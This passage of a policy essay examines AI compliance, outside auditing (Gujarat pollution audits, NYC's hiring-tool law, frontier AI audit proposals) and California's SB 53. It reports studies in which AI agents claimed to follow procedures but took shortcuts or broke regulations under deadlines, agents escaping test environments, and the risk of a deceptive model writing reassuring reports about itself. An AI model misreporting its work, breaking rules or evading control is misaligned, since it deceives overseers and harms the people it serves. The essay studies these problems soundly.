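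Compliance staff seem to have more influence over what outsiders learn. OpenAI describes an internal incident plan with definitions suited to engineers' day-to-day decisions. Staff investigate and contain an incident under that plan, and assess whether the law requires a report. They also decide what goes into the public account of a model. Most disputes with outsiders concern these kinds of judgements, such as whether to publish a risk tier or how many of 80 incidents to disclose. The gap between the 80 incidents and the 27 disclosed could reflect concealment, or a sensible decision not to announce every trivial failure in a test environment. It is impossible to tell which without a description of the incidents.

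Anthropic has built something close to a compliance department for its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant training and release decisions, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and receives reports that staff have broken it. The board gets quarterly updates on those reports, and a complaint about the officer can go straight to a director. Banks with influential risk officers had similar arrangements. Each year an outside firm checks whether the company has followed its main procedures, though Anthropic says this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

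Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more authority than most compliance chiefs but is not as independent as the title suggests. The officer and the chief executive jointly decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed, and they normally tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. Both bodies must approve in advance only when Anthropic's justification for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as risky. The officer and the chief executive also propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

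The public record probably understates what lawyers and compliance officers do. Legal advice is confidential, and a company has no reason to announce that its general counsel talked it out of a launch. OpenAI's lawyers may have argued for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra while the state was investigating, and Anthropic's may have objected to proposed promises that were left out of the RSP. By contrast, any watchdog can see from the system card that a risk tier is missing.

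## Whether outside checks keep paper and practice together

Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer's tests could have caught a dangerous model unless they see how staff ran them. Pessimists, optimists and people who expect a mixed result agree that this scrutiny matters. Pessimists think outside reviewers will settle for paperwork, while optimists think they will help the staff who want to do the job properly. People who expect a mixed result think reviewers will examine the risk of theft of model weights closely but loss of control only superficially, because they know how to inspect only the first. The amount of scrutiny is also uncertain, since most of the bodies that could provide it are new or do not exist yet.

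### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence that outside checks can work comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with a high potential to pollute to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's water and air, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, but the rules otherwise looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

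Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement at about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. The other plants carried on as before. For two years, the chosen plants had audits with four new features:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
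2. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool. It was 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was usually less than an honest audit cost.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

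The engineers also visited some plants under the old system and found that 56% of readings met the legal limits. Auditors had reported that about 85% did, and many of their readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the old system's false reports were not just the work of a few bad firms.

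About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

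Nearly all of the improvement under honest audits came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom threatened severe penalties for smaller violations. When its inspectors found pollution at up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power less than 10% of the time. Above ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time.

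Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. They warned that the engineers who repeated the readings might begin to collude with auditors after a few years. The regulator was convinced enough to adopt the reforms. Its leaders approved them in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that supported the study. Software now assigns the auditors.

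### Copying the Gujarat reforms for AI

States could easily copy some of this. New York already charges large developers for the office that will administer its AI law, so a state could collect auditors' fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. It could also set the fees high enough to cover thorough audits. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but if developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do in almost every audit market, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest as those in Gujarat.

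Random assignment is harder because only a few organisations can test a frontier model and only a few developers need them to. In the first year of the experiment, by contrast, 42 audit firms shared the work. Choosing at random among three auditors gives limited protection if each hopes to do other work for the same developer the next year.

Repeating the readings is the hardest part to copy. Two engineers who sample the same pipe with the same equipment should get roughly the same answer, but two laboratories that test whether a model is hiding an ability may disagree, and both may be wrong. A regulator could partly address this problem by testing auditors on a model with known flaws. Researchers could train a model to conceal a dangerous ability, give the model to several auditors and see which of them find the ability. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which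 an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the person monitoring it notices. An auditor that passed such a test might still miss a flaw that nobody had planted, but a failure would be informative.

### When companies keep promises to police themselves

The Gujarat experiment concerned the honesty of auditors. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined whether outside pressure makes companies keep promises to police themselves, which is closer to what SB 53 asks of a developer. It studied American industrial plants covered by the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

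Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make good use of a company's own wish to behave well but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

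Because regulators choose which plants to watch, the comparison is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised experiment would be. Still, the combination of close monitoring and voluntary promises is relevant here because SB 53 provides little of either. The law requires developers to write their frameworks, and no inspector visits to check whether they follow them. However, a general legal duty may damage a company's goodwill less than a threat aimed at one plant, and several developers had written safety policies before any law required one.

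The finding about competitors may matter more for AI. An executive who thinks rivals are skipping their tests is strongly tempted to skip one too. If a regulator watches every developer closely, each has less reason to fear losing customers by being honest. The nuclear operators' institute, INPO, gave its members that assurance by inspecting all of them.

### The first compulsory AI audits

New York City has already tried compulsory audits of AI, though for discrimination rather than catastrophe. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor compare each year how the tools treat applicants of different races and sexes. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the tools.

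For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and looked for audit reports and applicant notices from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Gerchick et al. (2025) later collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

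The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does this, so two employers can use identical software and only the one that admits to relying on it needs an audit. An employer without a published audit might therefore have no such tool, a tool it considers exempt, or an audit it has kept private. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which outsiders can count only the companies that comply.

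Employers had good reasons to decide they were exempt. NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) reported that the city's first proposal covered most automated hiring tools, but the final rule was narrower. Ben Fichter, whose company has audited tools for a few dozen vendors, said many employers argue that a tool falls outside the law because it does not entirely replace human judgement. The law's definition is broader than that, but applicants have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt.

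Publishing an audit could also be riskier for an employer than failing to publish one. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day per violation, or about $550,000 for a year-long violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a bad audit would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a tool looks suspect if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the group with the highest selection rate. Nearly all the published audits showed results above that threshold. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them.

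Local Law 144 does not forbid biased tools, so an employer could publish an audit showing serious bias every year and still comply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also largely let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their hiring software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually see how the vendor built it.

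### What happened when the state checked the city

The New York City agency that enforces Local Law 144 relied on complaints, but applicants were unlikely to complain about a tool they did not know existed. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the agency's first two years of enforcement. The agency had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

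The agency also had trouble receiving complaints. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city, and 75% of them went to the wrong place, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city has promised improvements, according to the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

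SB 53 avoids the worst of these problems. It applies to developers above set levels of computing power and revenue, so a large company can't exempt itself by describing its decisions differently. It also covers few enough companies that a regulator could read everything they publish. But covered companies still have some of the same discretion, because each makes the first judgement about whether an incident is reportable, and a regulator that waits for reports will learn mainly about the incidents companies decide to report.

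AI developers, too, have an incentive to avoid bad news. A developer that commissions a rigorous test may create a document that a state attorney general can later quote against it, so it might prefer an easier test, or prefer to discuss the results by phone rather than in writing. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends limited legal protection for auditing done in good faith. Too much protection would remove one of the few reasons developers have to act on an auditor's findings.

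### What a frontier audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by the researcher Miles Brundage and dozens of others, is the most detailed account of how outsiders should examine a frontier developer. Auditors would check whether the company's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices are adequate when judged against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The second task distinguishes this proposal from the New York City audits, which had no standard for the tool to meet.

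The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would look at the whole company, including models that only its staff use, because an audit of one released model would miss a dangerous model the company keeps for its own research, or a manager who overrules the safety team.

Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four assurance levels by how much confidence outsiders should have in the results. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions about only one system. Level 2 audits require more confidential information, cover more of the company, and rely less on its word. At level 4, auditors could rule out any important deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend level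 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading developers. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at levels 3 and 4.

Suppose a developer has promised an outside test of whether its model can help people make biological weapons. An auditor at level 1 might read the testing laboratory's report and examine the model. An auditor at level 2 might also interview the testers, read the minutes of the meeting that approved the release, and discover that the laboratory had asked for three weeks for testing and got four days. Both could confirm that the test took place, but the second would be much more likely to notice that it was too weak.

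Developers currently grant outside evaluators confidential access through individual contracts, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The proposal would give auditors access to staff, training processes and records of how the developer uses its computing power. Auditors would also choose their own measures, so a developer could not have them simply confirm that it had passed a test it picked itself. Some inspections could take place at the developer's offices under strict confidentiality agreements.

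An audit result would also expire when the facts behind it changed. Auditors would return periodically and after a major release or a serious incident, and software would monitor things that change daily. This is more demanding than Illinois's yearly audit, which could be out of date after the next major release.

To make auditors more independent, the proposal calls for them to disclose their financial ties to developers, for standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and for a waiting period when people move between auditors and developers. It says that ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the developer "should also be urgently explored". Given the evidence from Gujarat, payment should be more central to the plan. Auditors there already had certificates and limits on repeat business, but they became much more honest only when someone other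 than the firms they audited hired them, paid them and checked their figures.

Many of the proposal's contributors work at organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from the proposal. This is hard to avoid because few other people know enough to write it. Waiting periods between jobs would leave even fewer qualified people available for this work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, lists the current employers of people who worked on it. One writer has moved to the California office that receives developers' incident reports, another to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI.

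### What public authorities can do

The Carnegie report defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators settle on stricter rules. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices, because they know most about their models, and disclose their reasons. Public bodies are then supposed to verify what the companies say. The report accepts that this verification needs work, and that California has to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

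California has started to set up outside checks on AI. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release of 18 November from the Governor of California, describes two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a system of independent organisations that can assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law seems to require frontier developers to hire an outside assessor or auditor, since the release presents compulsory oversight as a new recommendation.

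The recommendations in the governor's announcement go much further than SB 53. The state would set minimum safety standards, whereas developers now choose their own. It would require independent testing during training, development and release. It could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. The legislature may still weaken or reject these proposals.

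The power to shut down a model would give California something like the Gujarat regulator's power to cut off a factory's electricity. The state can now seek fines under SB 53, and its November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws. Minimum standards would also address a weakness that better auditing cannot fix. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own policy has to accept a weak test if the policy calls for one.

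The European Union has stronger powers on paper. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A regulator that can examine a model directly needs to rely less on the developer's account of it.

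The Commission has yet to use most of these powers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the EU could punish a developer for what a model does after release but not for losing control of it in testing before release.

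Government safety institutes have expertise but rarely have enforcement powers. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ people who can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, but they work mainly by agreement with developers and cannot fine them. A state attorney general can take a developer to court but has few staff who could tell a good test from a bad one. The two kinds of body could fill these gaps by working together, but a developer may share less with an institute if it expects the findings to reach a prosecutor.

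### Limits of whistleblower protection

Until inspectors have routine access, employees are the people most likely to tell outsiders that a company is ignoring its policy or running a useless test. SB 53 protects some of them, but fewer than its sponsors first proposed. In July 2025 the bill covered employees and contractors of large developers who reported risks or violations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025). The final law covers only employees whose jobs include dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents.

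That leaves out many of the people who might notice a problem. An engineer who trains models may see one behave strangely but have no formal responsibility for safety. Outside testers, who often work as contractors, would know best if a developer had given them too little time, such as four days for a three-week job. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, but it is less help to someone who wants to report a danger that breaks no law.

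Under SB 53, employees are also more likely to expose a company that ignores its framework than one that follows a bad framework. An employee who learns that the company skipped a promised test can report a violation of the framework. If the employee instead thinks the test was too easy, the company has probably complied, so the employee would need reasonable grounds to believe that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Nobody may have such grounds, precisely because the test was weak.

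SB 53 also does not protect employees who disclose information to an outside evaluator or a journalist. An employee may reasonably want to ask an expert evaluator whether a result is alarming before accusing an employer of endangering the public. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, whatever the reason for it, may make others reluctant to ask.

A wider law would carry risks, because developers hold information that could help someone steal a model or build a weapon, and an employee can be mistaken about what is safe to share. Letting employees take confidential concerns to approved evaluators would be a reasonable compromise, particularly if California is going to register auditors anyway.

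### Auditors can decouple too

Auditors are an occupation too, and they may come to treat a completed checklist as good work for the same reasons compliance staff do. Michael Power's account of British auditing predicts this, and the old audit system in Gujarat is an example. It had certified professionals and a standard report, yet nearly three in ten readings falsely showed compliance. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

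International standards have a similar record. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified companies in China chose how thoroughly to comply based on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers checked, what penalties they expected from them, and their own capabilities. A developer with an ISO certificate for AI management might likewise comply more thoroughly if its largest customers examined its work than if they only asked to see the certificate.

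*Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that audits could become "a checkbox exercise". The main safeguard it proposes is an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to supervise the auditors of American public companies. This is sensible, but the new body could come to focus on paperwork as much as the auditors it supervised, and it would then need oversight too.

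In Gujarat, the chain of checks ended with an engineer taking a sample from a pipe. Some AI risks can be checked almost as directly. Skilled hackers can try to steal a model's weights, and a second team can try again a month later. An inspector can find out whether a laboratory received the model before its release and how long it had. Outside checks like these should make it much harder for a company to ignore its own policy.

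Loss of control has no equivalent of the pipe. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran its tests, and a supervisor can confirm that the auditor followed the accepted procedure, without either learning whether the model would escape if it had the chance. More layers of checking would produce more records but reveal little more about that risk.

Financial auditors can decline to give an opinion when they cannot get enough evidence. An AI auditor could similarly report that nobody has a test good enough to support the developer's claim. The value of that report would depend on who was allowed to act on it. If a rule put the burden of proof on the developer, the report could delay a release. Without such a rule, the developer could publish the auditor's doubts alongside the model and still comply with the law.

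## What changes if AI systems do the compliance work

The comparisons with banks, refineries and privacy departments all concern work done by people. AI systems can already draft reports, summarise test results and keep track of new laws, which is a large part of the job. *Toward Compliance Zero* (Ohm, 2025) predicts that AI will soon replace compliance experts, including outside consultants and in-house lawyers, and push the cost of compliance close to zero. If that is right, the profession could shrink before anyone finds out whether it can reduce catastrophic risk.

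Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, counts only the work of understanding a law and showing that a company has met it. The figure of nearly zero leaves out the cost of any change in conduct that the law requires. A developer that had to withhold a model would still lose the sales, even if an AI system made the report explaining that decision cheap to write.

### Which tasks AI could take over

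O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), two legal scholars, one of whom favours substantial rules for AI and the other a lighter touch, make the most careful version of the argument in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. They note that companies are building AI agents that can do a growing range of tasks on a computer. Much compliance work consists of such tasks, so agents should be able to do more of it over time, perhaps faster and more reliably than people. The cost of meeting any given rule would then fall, and legislators who estimate the burden of a new law from today's costs would overestimate it.

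Their list includes much of what safety staff do now. Agents could attack a model to find its weaknesses, run safety evaluations, help explain how a model reaches its decisions and handle some of the defence of its weights. Agents could also follow changes in the law, turn legal duties into internal procedures, file transparency reports, train employees and correspond with regulators.

O'Keefe and Frazier expect some compliance tasks to remain hard to automate. An AI agent cannot guard the door of a data centre, and some safety testing needs people to play the attacker. If a rule makes a developer wait six months before distributing a model's weights, more computing power cannot shorten the wait. Ohm adds to this list duties that require people to deal with one another, such as board review or public consultation, and rules that are badly drafted or ambiguous.

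SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds, so the most important compliance task under it is probably an ambiguous one. An AI agent could test a model for bioweapons capabilities and summarize the results overnight, but someone would still have to decide whether the test was hard enough and what result should stop a release.

### Rules that take effect only when compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier propose that some laws include an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps the law from taking effect until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a ban on exporting certain models without permission. It would cover a model that took more than $10 million of computing power to train and that made a novice 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halved the cost of doing so.

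Checking whether a model meets that description currently takes human experts and a lot of money. The ban would therefore start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could do it. The test could wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones. It would also have to cost at most $10,000 per model and be available to every company on fair terms. All of these numbers are illustrative.

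O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, present the proposal as a political trade in which people who want regulation agree to wait, and people who oppose it commit now to accepting it later. They argue that waiting should be fairly safe because an AI system too weak to automate compliance is probably also too weak to be very dangerous. They admit that this holds only for dangers that grow with general ability, and that some risks may arrive before the automation does. Their sample text doesn't force the Secretary to make a finding, so a hostile administration could also put it off.

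The accuracy requirement may be a bigger obstacle than the politics. Even if a test caught every dangerous model in a trial, the trial would need about 300 such models to establish with 95% confidence that the test misses fewer than 1%. Nobody has 300 independently built models that can help a novice make a pathogen, so a regulator would have to accept weaker evidence or leave the law dormant. Loss of control has no accepted test to automate, so a trigger of this kind could postpone the law indefinitely. The trigger suits the risks that compliance staff already find easiest to handle.

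O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest rewarding companies that properly use an approved compliance system. Regulators might inspect them less often or presume that they had obeyed the law, and a statute might even protect them from negligence suits. Companies that fed the system misleading information would lose this protection, and regulators would first need to be confident that the system made models safer. Without those conditions, the law would require judges to accept the existence of a compliance system as proof that it worked, as Edelman found they did with grievance procedures.

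### What has happened to compliance teams so far

There is little direct evidence that AI has reduced the number of compliance staff. The closest example in Ohm is a 2025 report that Meta would begin to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A plan to automate assessments does not show how many people lost their jobs or whether the assessments got worse.

Banks employ many compliance staff and have announced large job cuts, but the announcements describe broader groups of workers. Barclays said in October 2026 that it would cut 5,000 jobs, about 5% of its workforce, as it adopted more AI. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) reports that 60% of the cuts would fall on support functions. In the remarks quoted in *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs* (Mawson, 2026), the finance director singled out only software developers among the support staff.

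Standard Chartered plans to cut more than 15% of its corporate-function roles, or about 8,000 jobs, by 2030, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *渣打CEO回应AI失业潮* (2026). The bank's chief executive said it had automated away about 25,000 jobs in eleven years and created as many new ones, so it still employs around 100,000 people.

Jobs close to compliance seem to be disappearing. *AI's impact on operations has been brutally efficient* (Toulon, 2026) describes banks automating operations work, which is highly procedural, and some compliance work is just as procedural. But AI also creates compliance work. In a survey reported in *Why AI has eclipsed cyberattacks as firms' top compliance problem* (Sagalow, 2026), 85% of firms called AI a top compliance priority, compared with 37% for cybersecurity. The two trends could leave the profession the same size but with different people in it, as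 happened at Standard Chartered.

### Cheaper testing and cheaper documents

If companies keep their staff, automation could improve the work. A compliance officer who no longer spends most of the week filling in forms has time to ask whether the outside laboratory had enough time to test the model. Automation could also let a developer rerun its safety tests every time it changes a model. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that older methods are too slow for AI systems that keep changing, and that algorithms should check and steer a system throughout its life.

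AI also makes it easy to produce a convincing document about a test that nobody thought hard about. A detailed risk assessment used to take weeks, so a finished one was some evidence that people had spent that time on the problem. Suppose that 80% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones used to produce a thorough-looking assessment. A regulator who initially thought a company was equally likely to be careful or careless could read its assessment and be 80% confident that it was careful. If AI lets 80% of careless companies produce one too, the regulator would still be only 50% confident after reading it.

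Regulators can use AI as well. O'Keefe and Frazier imagine government systems that answer companies' questions almost instantly and analyse far more material than officials could read. Such a system might detect that a company's summary of a test contradicts an earlier filing, but it would need the underlying records to verify that the test took place as described.

Ohm also warns that if complying with any law costs almost nothing, legislators may be tempted to write laws too complicated for people to understand. A developer's directors could then approve a framework that their software had processed but no person had read properly.

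### Whether AI agents do what they say they did

Compliance depends on procedure, so it matters whether an agent follows the steps it was given. Shin (2026) tested this in *The Compliance Gap* by comparing what AI models wrote with the software's log of what they did. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files. The user wanted each file opened individually, but the models also had a tool that could process all the files at once. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 24B.

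Under the neutral version of the prompt, none of the six models followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it all ten times and then took the shortcut anyway. But Shin's example of the neutral wording is "check these files", which is a weak instruction. When the prompt said "do NOT batch read", compliance rose to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini, at least 90% for Gemini and Mistral, and only 10% for Llama. It stayed at zero for GPT-4o.

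Other tasks produced very different results, averaged here across the six models.

| Procedure the models were told to follow | Sessions in which they followed it |
|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing a file | 4% |
| Read three sources individually, compare them, then give a verdict | 20% |
| Read a file and report on it before going to the next | 63% |
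| Record the reason for each decision | 97% |

The models were very good at writing down reasons but very bad at masking personal data. A company that relied on them could have had a flawless audit trail for work that broke its privacy policy.

Nine raters without special expertise could not detect the problem by reading the models' answers. They looked at 29 pairs of sessions, and a majority of them failed to recognise any of the 15 in which the model had followed the procedure. AI judges that saw the same text were right at most 60% of the time, while automatic scoring of the logs was right at least 95% of the time.

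Shin proves that training gives a model no reason to prefer honest behaviour when it rewards the model's words without observing its actions. This is weaker than Shin's claim that such training makes this gap inevitable. The gap was also easy to reduce. Taking away the batch tools raised compliance from zero to 75%, and a single correction fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it.

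### How wording, fines and deadlines change an agent's behaviour

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, studied whether agents obey a law when disobeying it would please their employer. They had twelve models, ten of them with open weights, act as a company's purchasing assistant. An employee wanted toner cartridges. Suppliers with an environmental certificate charged at least $5,200 and took a week or more to deliver, while those without one charged about $3,000 and delivered in two or three days. The researchers ran each version of the scenario 25 times per model.

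When the researchers told the models that state regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models complied every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4, though it did not change for five models. The researchers estimated the expected fine at about $480, far less than the extra cost of complying. Gemini's compliance returned to 100% when the fine was large and likely. Some models evidently treated a small fine as a price, as parents did in a study of daycare centres that began charging for late pick-ups.

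Softer wording had a similar effect. When the instructions mentioned that a regulation covered such purchases but not what it required, compliance ranged from 100% for Qwen 3.5 Flash to 19% for GLM 4.7 Flash. Across all the wordings and fines, the models' average compliance rates ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. These averages make law-breaking look more common than it was, because one of the three wordings told the agent that certified suppliers were not mandatory.

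Deadlines reduced compliance the most. With the softer wording and a small fine, an urgent request cut every model's compliance to 9% or less. When the models were also told to obey all laws whatever the user asked, only Qwen returned to 100%, and four others stayed at 4% or below. In Shin's experiment, by contrast, mentioning a deadline made all six models more likely to follow the procedure. One likely reason for the difference is that the purchasing agents' certified suppliers were slower, so the deadline gave the agents a direct reason to break the rule.

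Most of the violations were easy to see, because in 96% of them the agent mentioned the regulation while recommending an uncertified supplier. Many agents corrected themselves when asked to double-check. In the remaining 4%, the agent did not mention the regulation, and the two models with the highest share of these silent violations were among the four most compliant overall. A reader can check a supplier's name against a list, but a finished report doesn't show whether an agent read 50 files or only skimmed them.

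Neither study provides much evidence about how often a frontier developer's own agents would break procedure at the end of 2026. Shin tested models from 2024 and 2025, and Okamoto and colleagues tested one rule in one simulated office, mostly on models that companies choose because they can run them privately. Newer models may do much better. The pressures in the studies are more likely to apply at a frontier developer than the measured rates are. An agent that prepares a safety review the day before a launch faces a deadline, a manager who wants a particular answer, and a law whose maximum fine is small relative to the company's revenue.

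Unlike with an employee, a company can test an agent in the same awkward situation a thousand times before trusting it, remove the tools that make shortcuts possible and keep a complete log. It also has a legal reason to do so, because SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith mistakes probably would not cover a developer that published an agent's claim to have reviewed every test if nobody had checked the log.

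### When a developer's model checks the developer's models

A frontier developer would probably use its own models for compliance work, and some of that work would be checking those same models or their successors. This is not much of a problem when the risk is theft of model weights. It could defeat the purpose when the risk is loss of control, since a model willing to deceive its developer could also overlook a warning sign or write a reassuring incident report. Using another company's model would help, although two models trained in similar ways may miss the same things.

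People could also redo a random sample of the agents' work, as the engineers in Gujarat did with the auditors' readings. These reviewers would need to know the work well enough to notice a mistake. Compliance staff usually gain that knowledge from years of routine cases, which companies will hand to AI systems first.

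## Signs that compliance work affects catastrophic risk

Outsiders seldom see compliance work being done, by people or by AI agents, so they have to infer from a few visible signs whether it changes what a developer does about catastrophic risk. A sign is informative if it is common at companies where compliance has real influence and rare at companies that only want the appearance of it. Informative signs are usually expensive to produce, because a company that only wants the appearance will spend as little as it can.

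### How much a sign should change an estimate

Suppose compliance work has real influence over catastrophic risk at 100 of 200 developers and is for show at the other 100. An observer who knows nothing else about a developer should put the chance of real influence at 50%. This table uses invented probabilities to show how different signs should change that estimate.

| What the observer learns | Probability if influence is real | Probability if it is for show | New estimate of real influence |
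|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has published a framework | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| It has not published one | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% |
| Its framework caused a costly delay to a release | 0.40 | 0.08 | 83% |
| Its framework has never caused such a delay | 0.60 | 0.92 | 39% |

Of the 185 companies that publish a framework, 95 (51%) have real influence. Only 48 companies have a costly delay that outsiders can trace to the framework, and 40 of those (83%) have real influence. A missing framework is more informative than a published one, because nearly every company publishes one. The lack of a delay is only mild evidence against a company, because it may never have had a model worth delaying.

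A second sign as strong as the delay would raise the estimate from 83% to 96% if it were independent of the first. Two signs from the same company blog post should count as little more than one.

Compliance work can influence a company's decisions without lowering catastrophic risk, since the test that delays a launch may be a weak one. Most of the ten signs below help identify companies that ignore their own policies, but only a few help identify companies with bad policies.

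### Power to stop a release, and a line to the board

The most informative sign is that someone outside the product team can stop a release and has done so. At banks, the risk function's influence seemed to matter more than the mere existence of a risk post. Prosecutors look for the same thing when deciding whether to charge a company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) instructs them to check whether a compliance programme is a "paper program", partly by asking whether compliance concerns have ever stopped or changed a deal.

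Public information about this power is incomplete. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. There is even less evidence of the power being used. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results, but has not said whether anyone had the power to require this.

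A company could fake this sign by crediting its framework for a delay caused by something else, such as a chip shortage. Outsiders could check whether the framework already contained the relevant rule, whether the company had set a release date, and whether the test result came before the decision.

Access to the board is easier to arrange, so it is a slightly less informative sign. It means that the head of compliance or risk regularly meets directors without the chief executive. A direct line to the board seemed to help banks in the 2008 crisis. The EU's code of practice also encourages separation of roles below the board. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a large developer can meet its duty to define responsibilities partly by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development.

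Such arrangements are uncommon in published frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' documents for SaferAI, a research organisation that rates AI developers. Eight scored zero on whether they have an executive risk officer. OpenAI scored 90% for its board safety committee, which has the power to reverse management's decisions. A company can easily reassure its board with quarterly presentations, so it would be more useful to know whether the committee has ever reversed a decision.

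### Technical staff, money and computing power

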